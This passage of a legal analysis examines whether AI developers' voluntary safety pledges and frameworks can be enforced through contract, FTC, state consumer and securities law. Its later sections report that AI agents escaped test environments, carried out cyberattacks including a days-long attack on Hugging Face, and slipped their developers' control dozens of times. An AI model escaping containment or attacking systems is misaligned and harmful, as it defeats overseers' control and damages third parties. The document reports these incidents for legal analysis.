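The letter of intent expired in May. By 5 July the companies had agreed essentially all the terms, but they never signed them. RTS kept working and Müller kept paying instalments of the price. On 25 August they agreed to change the order in which RTS would deliver the equipment. Nobody questioned whether they had a contract until November, after they had fallen out.

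The trial judge decided that the companies had a contract on some of the draft terms. The Court of Appeal decided that they had no contract, because clause 48 still applied. The UK Supreme Court disagreed with both courts in *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010), holding that by 25 August the companies had made a contract on the full terms and had waived the signature requirement through their conduct. It made no commercial sense to think that they had carried out a project of this size without any terms, or had accepted the price without the limits on liability that went with it.

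Under the American factors, clause 48 counted strongly against a contract, but the performance and the lack of open terms outweighed it. Performance would have counted for less if the companies had still been arguing over important terms. In *British Steel v Cleveland Bridge* (1984), a manufacturer delivered steel while the parties disputed how much it would owe for late or faulty goods. The judge found no contract because he could not tell what liability the manufacturer would have accepted.

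### What "subject to contract" does

English lawyers write "subject to contract" on a draft to put a deal in the third class. The phrase normally means that either side can withdraw for any reason before signing, as the Miles family did in their negotiations with the Walford brothers. The High Court of Australia added that no wording has this effect in every case, because the effect always depends on what the parties intended.

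American courts enforce similar wording if it is clear. In *Chalker Energy Partners III v. Le Norman Operating* (2020), a bidder for oil and gas assets thought it had made a deal by email, but it had earlier signed a confidentiality agreement under which neither side had any obligation until a definitive contract was signed. The Texas Supreme Court enforced that clause against the bidder. Mondaq's *When is a deal actually a deal under Texas law* stresses that such a clause must be unequivocal.

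The parties can later give up this protection, as RTS and Müller did, although English judges do not readily find that they have. Astris Law's *Masters v Cameron when negotiations become binding* gives a similar warning about a recent Australian decision, which was under appeal in 2026. A court may hold people to a deal they marked "subject to contract" if they then act as though it were final.

### Does any mention of a later text mean "not yet"?

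A developer's lawyer could argue that anyone who refers to a future formal text shows that they don't mean to be bound until it exists. Judges have some sympathy for this view. In a 1959 case, a judge of the High Court of Australia admitted to being "always reluctant" to find a contract when the parties expected a formal document. In the Tribune loan case, Judge Leval recognised a strong presumption against binding people who leave terms open and expect further approvals and contract documents.

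A practical reason for this reluctance is that companies could hardly discuss a safety code frankly if a court might later hold them all to one of their drafts.

But the argument is wrong as a general rule. In *Rossiter v Miller* (1878), Lord Blackburn said that a plan to prepare and sign a formal agreement does not by itself show that the parties are still negotiating. He looked at whether the people drawing up the document could change the terms. A typist preparing a clean copy can't, but Mrs Cameron's solicitors could, because they were free to add terms of their own.

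A party may argue that it is not bound until the formal agreement is signed. Courts accept this argument when the parties have expressly made the deal depend on signature, or when the document is supposed to settle something important. The size and complexity of the deal also support the argument, as in *Adjustrite*. Courts reject it when the document would only repeat what the parties have already settled, and sometimes when the parties have performed so much of the deal that neither can plausibly claim to be waiting for a signature.

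### Three promises about a future text

Suppose that six AI developers make an agreement that meets the other requirements of a contract and says nothing about being "subject to contract". It contains three promises:

> *The attached code.* Each company will sign the code in Annex 1 by 31 March 2027.
>
> *The institute's code.* Each company will adopt the testing code that the Model Safety Institute publishes by 30 September 2027.
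>
> *Future regulation.* Each company will support future regulation of advanced AI.

Annex 1 is a complete code with thresholds, tests and rules for auditors. The institute is an invented body, independent of the companies.

The promise to sign the attached code is a Type I agreement, because the companies have nothing left to negotiate. Suppose one company refuses to sign on 31 March because its newest model fails a test in the annex. The others could ask a judge to order it to sign, as in *Niesmann*. The company would reply that if everyone had meant to be bound already, they would have signed the code straight away.

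Whether that reply succeeds depends on the reason for the delay. If the companies wanted time to train staff and hire auditors, they had already committed themselves. But if they wanted their boards to make a final decision on whether to go ahead, they were not yet bound, like Mrs Cameron. A careful drafter would state the reason in the clause.

The promise to adopt the institute's code is also closer to a Type I agreement than to an agreement to agree, even though the code has not been written. As with the panel in Clause B, the companies have accepted another body's decision, but not every possible decision. If the institute published a "testing code" that also limited executive pay, a company could fairly object that it had promised to adopt only rules about testing.

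The clause would not bind if each company promised to adopt the code that the institute publishes "and signatories approve". All six would keep the freedom to refuse, so it would be an agreement to agree. The same is true if the institute is in fact a committee of the six companies that decides unanimously. If the committee decides by majority vote, the promise can bind, because each company has accepted the risk of being outvoted. The companies invited to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI took no such risk, since they could read the finished text before deciding whether to sign.

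The promise to support future regulation is neither a Type I agreement nor an agreement to agree. It does not identify a text to adopt, or commit the companies to agreeing on one. A company could support a weak bill, oppose a strong one and say that it had kept its word. If the companies had promised to endorse a named bill in writing by 1 June, a judge could at least tell whether they had done so. Even then, endorsing the bill would not be a promise to obey it before it became law.

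Whether companies promised to sign or only to negotiate also affects what a rival can recover. In the earlier example of sham talks, Lab A had to prove that all six companies would have agreed on a standard if Lab B had been honest. If they had already settled a code and promised to sign it, Lab A would not need to prove this. It could claim expectation damages based on the code's terms, though it would still have to show that Lab B's refusal had cost it money. An order to comply with the code would probably be worth more to Lab A than damages.

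### The Accord's auditors and its reference to future laws

The Accord mentions updated safety standards and possible laws, neither of which exists yet, but the duty to use an external auditor does not depend on either.

The signatories committed to the audits whether or not any law requires them. The audits do not depend on the joint standards either. According to webindia123, the auditor assesses whether a company's own controls are "operating as intended". An auditor can do that without a common standard, although a company with weak controls might then pass.

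The duty to have an auditor is thus a present commitment. The Accord set no date for it, but the companies later made it more definite by undertaking to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. If the Accord were a contract, it would resemble the fourth Australian class, in which the parties accept certain duties now and expect to add others by agreement. Failure to agree the updated standards would not cancel the duty to have an auditor. In the Müller case, the UK Supreme Court endorsed the underlying principle that parties can bind themselves while leaving even important matters for later, unless the gap makes the whole contract unworkable or too uncertain.

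A company's lawyer would have a stronger argument that the signatories never meant the Accord to be a contract. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. This omission alone would not matter much, because many contracts leave remedies to the general law, but it fits with the other evidence that the signatories did not expect to be sued.

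Hiring the auditors would not change this the way performance did for RTS and Müller. RTS was supplying machinery and Müller was paying for it, which companies rarely do without a contract. A developer might hire an auditor to reassure customers, satisfy an insurer or please the White House, so the hiring is weak evidence that it thought the Accord legally required it to.

The suggestion that laws might follow is not a promise, because none of the signatories undertook to propose a law, support one or even refrain from lobbying against one.

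## Whether the missing terms were later supplied

Many clauses in the pledges depend on documents that did not exist when the companies signed. A judge would also consider what a company later published or did, because that can supply the missing terms.

### How a later act can make a promise definite

Under section 34 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a contract can be certain enough even if it lets one side choose some of the terms later. Under the same section, part performance can remove an initial uncertainty, and if someone has acted in reliance on the agreement, a court may grant a remedy even though some uncertainty remains.

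Suppose a testing firm agrees to run "suitable safety tests" on a developer's models every month for a fixed fee. At first nobody can say which tests are suitable. The firm runs the same forty tests each month for ten months, and the developer pays every invoice. If the firm drops thirty of them in the eleventh month, a judge can use the first ten months as evidence of what both sides meant by "suitable".

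A later choice can have the same effect. Williston, in *The Law of Contracts*, a classic American treatise, explains that an offer is indefinite if it leaves a choice of terms to the person accepting it, but that the agreement becomes definite once that person chooses. In *Arbitron v. Tralyn Broadcasting* (2005), a radio ratings company could set a new licence fee if its customer acquired more stations. The Second Circuit held that this clause was certain enough under New York law because the contract let the company set the fee without a further agreement.

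The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a threshold works in a similar way, because a company that publishes its thresholds supplies the missing term. But section 34 only cures uncertainty. It doesn't establish that the companies meant to be bound or that anyone gave them consideration, which are the harder problems for a claimant. One company's document also can't settle a standard that six companies agreed to write together.

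Whether a company later published the missing terms matters even if its pledge was never a contract. Courts and regulators applying consumer law, securities law or the newer AI statutes can compare a specific published figure with the company's conduct.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Seoul signatories had until the summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories shortly afterwards. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to the summary in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025). The best grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project assessed every component of the pledge, so a company could publish a framework and still lose marks, as Meta did.

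METR's count covers only whether companies published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) listed twelve published frameworks in March, and the December edition still listed twelve, although four more companies had joined the pledge by then. Ten of the twelve came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two from Magic and Nvidia. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, also counted twelve in early 2026 (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

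Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted as a frontier AI safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats two others as intermediate cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The most definite promise in the Seoul Commitments is to publish a safety framework by a deadline. If the commitments were a contract, Mistral's breach of that promise would be easy to prove, because it signed in May 2024 and did not publish a framework in time. But the most important promise depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself, so it stays undefined for any company that, like Mistral, publishes none.

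### Could an outsider test the thresholds?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Low totals are unsurprising, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. The scores for individual criteria are more useful here.

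Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on numerical thresholds for risk, so at most four had figures of much use to an outsider. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest acceptable rate at which users get round them.

| Company | What its framework contains | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research: a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Yes, but only with OpenAI's internal records |
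| **Naver** | A promise to evaluate models every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | The three-month part, easily |
| **xAI** | A limit on harm from misuse: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Only after the harm, because xAI sets no acceptable probability |
| **Google DeepMind** | Capability levels that carry a "heightened risk of severe harm" | No, because it does not define the phrase |

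OpenAI's threshold is precise, but the public can't see how fast its research is going. A claimant whose lawsuit survived the early stages could demand the records, but everyone else would have to rely on the company's own account. Naver's schedule is much easier to check, although it doesn't indicate how dangerous a model may be. Yet Naver scored only 10 per cent overall, below xAI's 16 per cent.

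A standard can also be precise without being sensible. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well on their criteria even if it set its threshold too high to identify a dangerous model before release.

### How companies performed on the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues for the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, examines how companies carried out the 2023 White House commitments. It covers the fifteen companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

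The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the wording required. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had had the least time. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45.

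Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and eleven of them scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every listed risk. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing information with the government, because of their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. No company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

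A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a firm may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies averaged 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of the sixteen made no models that produce either and got the points anyway.

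The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to uneven documentation and partly to the vagueness of the commitments. The vagueness would worry a claimant, because the scorers were careful readers who had already reduced the text to yes-or-no questions, and lawyers for opposing sides would disagree more often. Later conduct had not made the commitments definite, since companies did different things and each could say that it had complied.

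### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company that supplies a missing term on its own can usually replace it the same way. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It later called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable (quoted by Williams and Freund).

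Anthropic removed that commitment in its 2026 rewrite. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)). It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

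Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying if it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, it "would strongly consider pausing".

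Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could achieve the highest levels of security alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the company could have said from the start that its promise depended on its rivals. The commenter had talked to Anthropic employees and never heard them describe it that way.

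The old promise had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. A judge reading the whole document would probably have treated the promise as conditional even before 2026. Williams and Freund still think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

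They disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it, particularly because they valued the new risk reports and a new roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals. On balance they also preferred honesty about Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not keep. That is a reasonable view of how a company should behave, but the rewrite leaves a claimant with very little. Before February 2026 the claimant could at least have argued about whether the escape clause applied, whereas now, in most situations, there is no promise to pause.

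### OpenAI makes its release rule less exact

Just before the summit in France, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presented the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, as progress on the promises it had made at earlier summits, including Seoul. If the Seoul Commitments were a contract, the update would be useful evidence that OpenAI itself had identified the document that supplied the missing terms, though the company replaced that document two months later.

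Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could release only models that scored medium or below, and could continue developing only those that scored high or below. Under the April 2025 version, it may release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both rules depend on OpenAI's judgment, but the old one produced a score that others could compare with the decision to release, whereas now they have to argue about what is sufficient.

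OpenAI said the revision focused more sharply on the most serious risks. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company had also cut back its promise to test fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose) without including this in its list of changes.

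A clause that depends on competitors' behaviour is not necessarily illusory, since the company doesn't control what its competitors do. But Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let the whole industry weaken its standards. If one lab relaxes its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both, without any of them breaking its own framework.

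### Does a right to amend leave any obligation?

A company that reserves the right to change its promise usually still has some obligation. American courts tend to ask whether the company can change the promise retroactively and without notice. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), an employer had reserved the right to change its arbitration scheme. The Texas Supreme Court held that the employer's promise to arbitrate was not illusory, because it had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme and could not apply changes to disputes it already knew about.

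The California Supreme Court decided a closer case in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). Pacific Bell, a telephone company, had told its managers that it would find them other jobs if theirs disappeared, as long as its business plans did not materially change. Several years later it withdrew the policy. The policy was binding while it lasted, but the court held, by four votes to three, that the company could withdraw it because it had lasted a reasonable time, the managers had reasonable notice, and they kept any benefits already due to them.

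Suppose Anthropic's policy were a contract. Its rules for changes require the board to approve an amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences. It could therefore change a threshold and release a model on the same day. A California judge might object to the lack of notice. If not, Anthropic would still have to follow the current version until it replaced it, and make changes openly. Secretly ignoring a threshold would therefore be a breach, but removing it through a published amendment might not be.

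The order of events would matter too. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds (Stelling and colleagues). If the draft had been a binding promise, the August text would not have excused the July release. Because it was only a draft, xAI had probably promised nothing about those thresholds. But it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, and it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them.

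Frequent changes make a threshold harder to rely on, even when the reasons for them are honest. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and two of those revisions changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold merely because AI tools have made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. The overall pace must also have roughly doubled, or the models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. A claimant would struggle to call that bad faith, but anyone who had planned around the April version would have to redo those plans.

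The Seoul Commitments provide one modest protection by requiring signatories to publicly explain changes to their approach. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. A company that did so may have broken a definite part of the Seoul pledge, even if it was free to weaken its framework.

### What is due under the Accord, and what is done

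All six signatories of the Accord have agreed to have an internal team, an external auditor and a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards a month later. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the December meeting, described what the companies would do but did not name any that had already done so.

Some of the companies may be able to point to arrangements they already have. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures. But that reviewer doesn't assess results, whereas the Accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work. If Anthropic named its existing reviewer as its auditor without widening the job, it would meet the deadline but arguably not the commitment. Other signatories seem to have less in place. Seven of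 the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined did not mention internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

The January standards could supply some of the missing terms if the companies publish them. A judge or customer could then compare each company's controls with the standards it published. If the standards stay private, outsiders will know only that they exist. The auditors have no deadline, so the first evidence of whether the controls work could come long after January.

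### Legally empty and empty in practice

A promise that no court would enforce can still change what a company does. Anthropic says its original policy led it to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 to comply with its own rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy and might have built the filters anyway, but it put the safeguards in place without a lawsuit.

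All sixteen companies in the AIES study kept their promise to report what their models can do, which they also do to sell those models. A court could easily enforce that promise, but doing so would change almost nothing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

A company could meet its most definite commitment under the Accord by hiring an auditor on 30 December, even if it never showed the auditor a test result and no model became safer. Another company might give its auditor full access and delay a release because of what the auditor finds, although no court could have ordered it to do either.

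## Liability for misleading statements and for carelessness

The hospital group that bought a model after reading that its developer would hire an external auditor by 31 December probably can't enforce that pledge as a contract. But if the developer has hired nobody by January and says on its website that an independent auditor is checking its models, it has made a false statement to its customers. The law on misleading statements applies even if nobody gave anything in return for the pledge.

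### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983), the agency that enforces the Act, set out three elements of deception:

1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
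3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not need to show consideration, because section 5 exists to stop sellers from distorting buyers' choices, and a promise made for nothing in return can do that too. The agency also does not need to show that anyone relied on the promise, although a claimant in promissory estoppel must prove reliance. Fair notes in an outline of the law that the agency need not prove actual injury.

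The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary customer. Kraft, for example, truthfully advertised that it made each slice of its processed cheese from five ounces of milk. But the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and processing removed about 30 per cent of the calcium. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against Kraft.

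This approach would have made Anthropic's old promise to pause riskier for the company under consumer law than under contract law. The escape clause was in a footnote, and the FTC warns in its statement that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. Still, few people choosing a chatbot had read the promise.

A developer can make vague boasts, such as calling itself "passionate about safety", without much legal risk, because the FTC generally ignores boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The risk grows when specific claims surround the boast. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", and the FTC refused to treat the phrase as harmless because the rest of the advertisement grossly exaggerated what the antenna could do.

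States have similar laws, and many let customers sue, which section 5 does not. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property and can seek a refund or an injunction, but not damages. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue over locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A." if they would not otherwise have bought them. A customer who paid for a model falsely described as "independently audited" could make the same argument.

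### Could the FTC enforce the 2023 commitments?

Four days after the White House announced the first commitments in July 2023, a lawyer at Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the FTC could enforce them. Senior people from all seven companies had publicly affirmed the commitments, and at least some of the companies had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even one made in a blog post.

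The lawyer pointed out that the FTC had already done this with voluntary codes. It had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It had also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own principles. The lawyer conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the AI companies leeway, but thought the FTC could already act on some commitments, including those to test for listed risks and to report what models can and cannot do.

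The argument is sound, but the data-transfer cases support only part of it. In many of them, a company still claimed to be certified after its certification had lapsed, which the FTC could prove from a register. The AI commitments have no register and set no minimum amount of testing. Even Wang and colleagues' two scorers did not always agree on whether a company had kept them.

The lawyer also admitted that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, so judges have seldom tested its reasoning. The agency has the most relevant experience with promises about security, such as the commitment to protect model weights. *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024) counts the cases the agency had brought over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court cancelled an FTC order that required a medical laboratory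 to run a reasonable security programme after it had exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The court cancelled the order because it did not make clear what the laboratory had to do. The vagueness that prevents a pledge from being a contract can therefore also cause problems when the FTC asks for an order.

A developer might also object that it was discussing public policy at the White House, not advertising. Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), after it was sued over press releases and letters denying that its suppliers mistreated workers. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that these statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. The objection would be even harder to sustain for a developer that repeats its pledge on a sales page.

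Materiality is less of an obstacle, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. A developer could argue that someone who uses a chatbot to write letters doesn't care whether its maker tests for biological weapons. But the FTC considers how a statement affects the group it is aimed at, and the hospital group probably does care.

The Accord's promise to meet and write standards gives the FTC little basis for a case, because it implies only that the companies intend to meet. The promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December gives it a much better one, since the FTC can demand the engagement letter. The FTC's case would be strongest against a company that falsely claimed afterwards to have met the deadline.

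The FTC usually responds to a first deception by ordering the company to stop and can't normally fine it, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 after the FTC accused it of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser in breach of an earlier privacy order. A voluntary promise can therefore gain legal force in two stages, first when a company settles a deception case by accepting an order, and then when the FTC seeks penalties for breaking it.

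### A broken promise and an insincere one

Suppose a developer promises in early December to hire an auditor by the end of the month. It chooses one, but on 28 December the auditor discovers a conflict of interest and withdraws. The developer has broken its promise but hasn't misled anyone, because it meant what it said. If its finance chief had refused to pay for any auditor before the promise was made, the promise would have been misleading, because promising to do something implies that you intend to do it.

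Fraud law relies on this distinction, as the judge's ruling on Brockman's notes in Musk's case showed. In *Tarmann v. State Farm* (1991), an insurer promised to pay for a driver's car repairs but didn't. The California Court of Appeal held that she couldn't sue over a merely careless promise and had to show that the insurer had never intended to pay.

The FTC has more freedom because it does not have to prove an intention to deceive. Its 1983 statement lists failure to perform promised services among the practices found deceptive. The FTC could therefore argue that a developer misled customers by promising an audit with no realistic plan to get one, even if the developer vaguely hoped to find an auditor.

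A company that honestly changes its mind must be careful about what it keeps advertising. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company, which settled, had also rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. By analogy, a developer can openly adopt a weaker safety framework for future customers, but is in a worse position if it applies the change to customers who have already paid for a year under the old one.

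### The FTC and the companies it is investigating

The FTC under President Trump has pursued false claims about AI while avoiding broad liability for AI tools, according to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026). In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own order against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake customer reviews, reasoning that the possibility of misuse did not make the tool illegal. But it finalised an order against Workado, which had allegedly overstated how well its software detected AI-written text. A proposed settlement with Air AI over claims about earnings, refunds and performance included an $18 million judgment.

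The FTC could still bring a case over a safety pledge under this policy, because it would be objecting to what the developer told customers. However, these earlier cases mostly concerned what a product could do or earn, which is easier to test than how carefully a company developed it.

The FTC has since turned to the largest developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) notes that the news came one day after the companies signed the Accord.

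On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, that the agency wanted marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is not an accusation, but investigators would need both kinds of material to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

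In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan argued that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the Accord. He did not explain which of them are definite enough to enforce. The best candidate, the auditor deadline, came two months later.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December dates with the companies. Stan reports that he attended the meeting, so he knows what the companies pledged, but he may be reluctant to announce that a White House initiative has failed. If the FTC brought a case before its own commissioners, the company might ask him to recuse himself. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court set aside a decision against a school because the FTC's chairman had appeared to prejudge the case in a speech.

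### State lawsuits over safety claims

Attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

Nine days later, Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation and an order requiring a court-appointed expert to approve new models. If Texas wins that order, it will have used a law against misleading customers to impose stricter outside control than the Accord's signatories promised.

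California's case is closer to the subject of the joint pledges. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

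In the complaint's opening paragraphs, California relies on OpenAI's own assurances, not a joint pledge. A victory for California would still help someone suing over a pledge, because a court would have accepted that statements about how a developer tests unreleased models can mislead the public. California also sues for public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on OpenAI having misled anyone.

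Four non-profits have sued five of the Accord's six signatories (all except Nvidia) for unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and treats them as true. A developer that is honest about danger is less likely to mislead customers, but its warnings give other claimants evidence that it knew about the risk.

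No court appears to have decided whether breaking a joint AI safety pledge is deceptive.

### When a safety statement misleads investors

Almost all of the Accord's signatories now have public shareholders. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have had them for years. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the banks handling its offering had then bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion at $83 each. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June for a possible listing.

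The main American rule on misleading investors, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Courts usually presume reliance if the shares trade in an efficient market, because the price reflects the company's public statements. An investor may therefore have a claim without having read the pledge.

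Companies often defend themselves by calling a statement aspirational. The Ninth Circuit accepted this defense in *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). HP's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the company's code of conduct and then resigned after an investigation found that he had broken it. Shareholders sued and lost because the code described how HP wanted people to behave, and HP had never claimed that everyone obeyed it.

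The judge in *In re Massey Energy* (2012), by contrast, let the shareholders' claim proceed, without deciding whether their allegations were true. An explosion at one of the company's coal mines in West Virginia had killed 29 people in 2010. Massey had told investors that it was a leader in safety and had published injury rates to support this. The shareholders alleged that the rates were false and that the company had concealed serious safety problems. The company that had bought Massey later settled for $265 million.

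A signature on the Accord resembles HP's code, since it mostly describes how developers ought to behave. A statement that "no model we have released exceeds our thresholds" would be more like Massey's injury rates, because test results could prove it false. A developer might prefer to write, "We believe our safeguards are sufficient." Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court decision about share offerings, an opinion like this can still mislead if the company doesn't believe it or leaves out an important fact about its basis, such as that nobody had tested the safeguards.

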